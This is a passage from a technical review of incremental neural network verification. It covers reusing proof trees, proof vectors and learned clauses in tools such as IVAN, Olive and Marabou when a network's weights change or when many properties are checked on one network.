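IVAN may also make certificates smaller. It is not designed to write them, but the leaves of its final tree are what an APTP file needs. On the query with the largest speedup, verification time fell from 75.54 seconds to 1.73. The baseline's tree had 345 nodes, 173 of them leaves, while IVAN's had 14 leaves. An APTP certificate made from IVAN's tree would have had about a twelfth as many leaves to check, though this was an extreme case.

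For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues also prove how large a change the old tree can tolerate without new splits. They write the property as C·Y ≥ 0, where Y is the list of outputs and C is a list of weights. If E is the matrix of weight changes, the old tree is sufficient when

‖E‖ ≤ LB/(‖C‖·η).

Here ‖E‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. LB is the lower bound on C·Y that the old tree proved, and η is the maximum possible length of the vector of values entering the last layer. Suppose LB is 2, η is 10, and the property compares two class scores, so ‖C‖ is √2. The permitted change is then about 0.14. The theorem does not cover the quantisation tests, which changed other layers too.

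In 2025, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues introduced Olive in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*. Olive first visits the branches of the old tree that are most likely to contain a violation. They tested it on 1,445 problems from 15 networks, which they made by quantising five original networks or removing some of their weights. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when a violation existed and about as fast when the property held, as one would expect, since an UNSAT proof has to close every branch. It is therefore more useful for finding faults during development than for producing certificates at release.

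### Testing old proof vectors on new equations

The equations in Marabou's tableau contain the network's weights, so a proof vector that refuted a leaf of the old network may not refute the same leaf of the new one. The checker can test this by repeating its usual calculation with the new equations. If the leaf passes, the vector is a valid refutation, even though it was produced for the old network. None of the work on Marabou's certificates described here tests this kind of reuse.

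For the toy leaf with both neurons active, the old vector was (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), and the sum was at most −2. With the new weights, the equations combine into

−2·x1 + 2.2·x2 + 0.1·f1 − b2 = 0.

The terms in f1 no longer cancel, so the checker needs an upper bound on f1. The old bound of 4 is invalid because b1 can now reach 3 + 1.1 = 4.1. With the correct bound, the left-hand side is at most −4 + 2.2 + 0.41 − 0 = −1.39. The vector still works, but its slack, the margin below zero, has fallen from 2 to 1.39.

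More generally, let Δc_j be the change in the coefficient of variable j. If the variables' bounds stay the same, the largest value rises by at most the sum of

|Δc_j|·max(|l_j|, |u_j|)

over all variables. A vector is certain to survive if this total is less than its slack. If any bounds have become looser, the checker has to use the new ones and account for the extra loss of slack.

A vector can fail even though its leaf is still impossible. Suppose the first equation stays the same and the second becomes b2 = −f1. The old vector leaves a term of 1·f1 in the sum, which can then reach −4 + 2 + 4 = 2. But f1 is at least 1, so b2 is at most −1 and the leaf still has no solution. The vector (−1, 1, 0, −1, 0) proves this. So when an old vector fails, the verifier has to solve that leaf again to find out whether the property still holds. If the linear constraints now have a solution, it may also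 have to split the leaf.

Lemmas make reuse harder. The single-leaf proof of the original toy query contains the lemma f1 ≥ 1, which is false for the network with b1 = x1 − 1.1·x2, so the checker would have to reject it. Changing the recorded bound to 0.9 repairs this proof, but in a large certificate a weaker lemma could reduce the slack of many later vectors. Certificates shrunk by Isac and colleagues' method may be especially fragile, since the method removes lemmas by using up slack.

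Another approach is to prove the property for a range of weights from the start. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with an interval and computes the possible outputs once. The result remains valid as long as the weights stay inside their intervals. Wider intervals allow larger changes but loosen the output bounds, so the verifier may fail to prove the property.

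Proof vectors could support a certificate of this kind. The coefficients in the weighted sum would become intervals, and the checker would use the worst value in each. In the toy leaf, the sum is at most −1.39 for every network whose weight on x2 is between −1.1 and −1 and whose weight on f1 is between −2 and −1.9. When the weights changed, the checker would therefore only have to confirm for this leaf that they were still in these ranges.

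### Sharing proofs while the weights stay fixed

At release the weights are fixed, but the team may still need 200 proofs about the same network. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher et al., 2022) describes a verifier that reuses part of one proof in another. For each region of inputs, the verifier computes, layer by layer, a shape that contains every value the neurons can take. If the shape for a new region fits inside one from a completed proof at the same layer, the rest of that proof applies to the new region too.

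The team measured how often this happens on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, trained to be robust. They chose 1,000 images for which they had already proved robustness to small changes in every pixel. On each image, they placed a 2-by-2 patch at two random positions and let the pixels inside it take any value. These regions do not fit inside the original ones at the input, because the original ones allow only small changes to each pixel.

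| Largest change to each pixel in the original proof | Patches that fit after layer 1 | Patches that fit after layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 82.7% |
| 0.2 | 62.9% | 86.6% |

A match after a later layer is more likely but saves less work, because by then the verifier has already processed most of the network. The high match rates may also depend partly on the simple method used to compute the shapes, which makes them larger at each layer, so one is more likely to contain another. In the team's wider tests, up to 95% of proofs matched.

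Fischer and colleagues use "certificate" for a proof that the verifier reuses internally, not a file for a separate checker. A release certificate could use the same idea. It would contain one proof that every point in the shared shape leads to the right class and, for each property, a short proof that the property's region fits inside that shape. But the shared shape is larger than any single property requires, so its proof could need more leaves.

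Reusing learned clauses also works only while the weights stay the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* tested reuse on three tasks. The first was to find, for each of 1,000 images, the largest radius within which a digit classifier is robust. Reuse reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images solved from 160 to 185.

The second task used 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system. Whenever Marabou timed out, it split the input box in half and passed the learned clauses to both halves. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

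The third task was to find a small set of pixels that determines a traffic-sign classifier's answer, whatever values the other pixels take. On the 70 images where Marabou had clauses to reuse, the sets it found within the time limit averaged 844 pixels with reuse and 849 without.

The docking queries came from a process much like the development stage that Duong and colleagues have in mind, in which a verifier finds violations, developers retrain the network, and the verifier runs again. But clauses were reused only between parts of the same query, never across versions of the network. Retraining can make a previously impossible combination of phases possible, so a checker would have to confirm each clause with the new weights before using it. It could re-evaluate the clause's proof vector, if the verifier had saved it, or solve the combination as a leaf problem. POSTECH's *Utilization of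 Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification* describes a planned database of such combinations for use on similar networks, but had reported no results by October 2025.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) instead applies IVAN's idea to a series of robustness queries on one network, starting each search from the leaves of an earlier tree. This speeds up the verifier. The final leaves could again serve as an APTP certificate, but the checker would still have to refute every leaf for each query.
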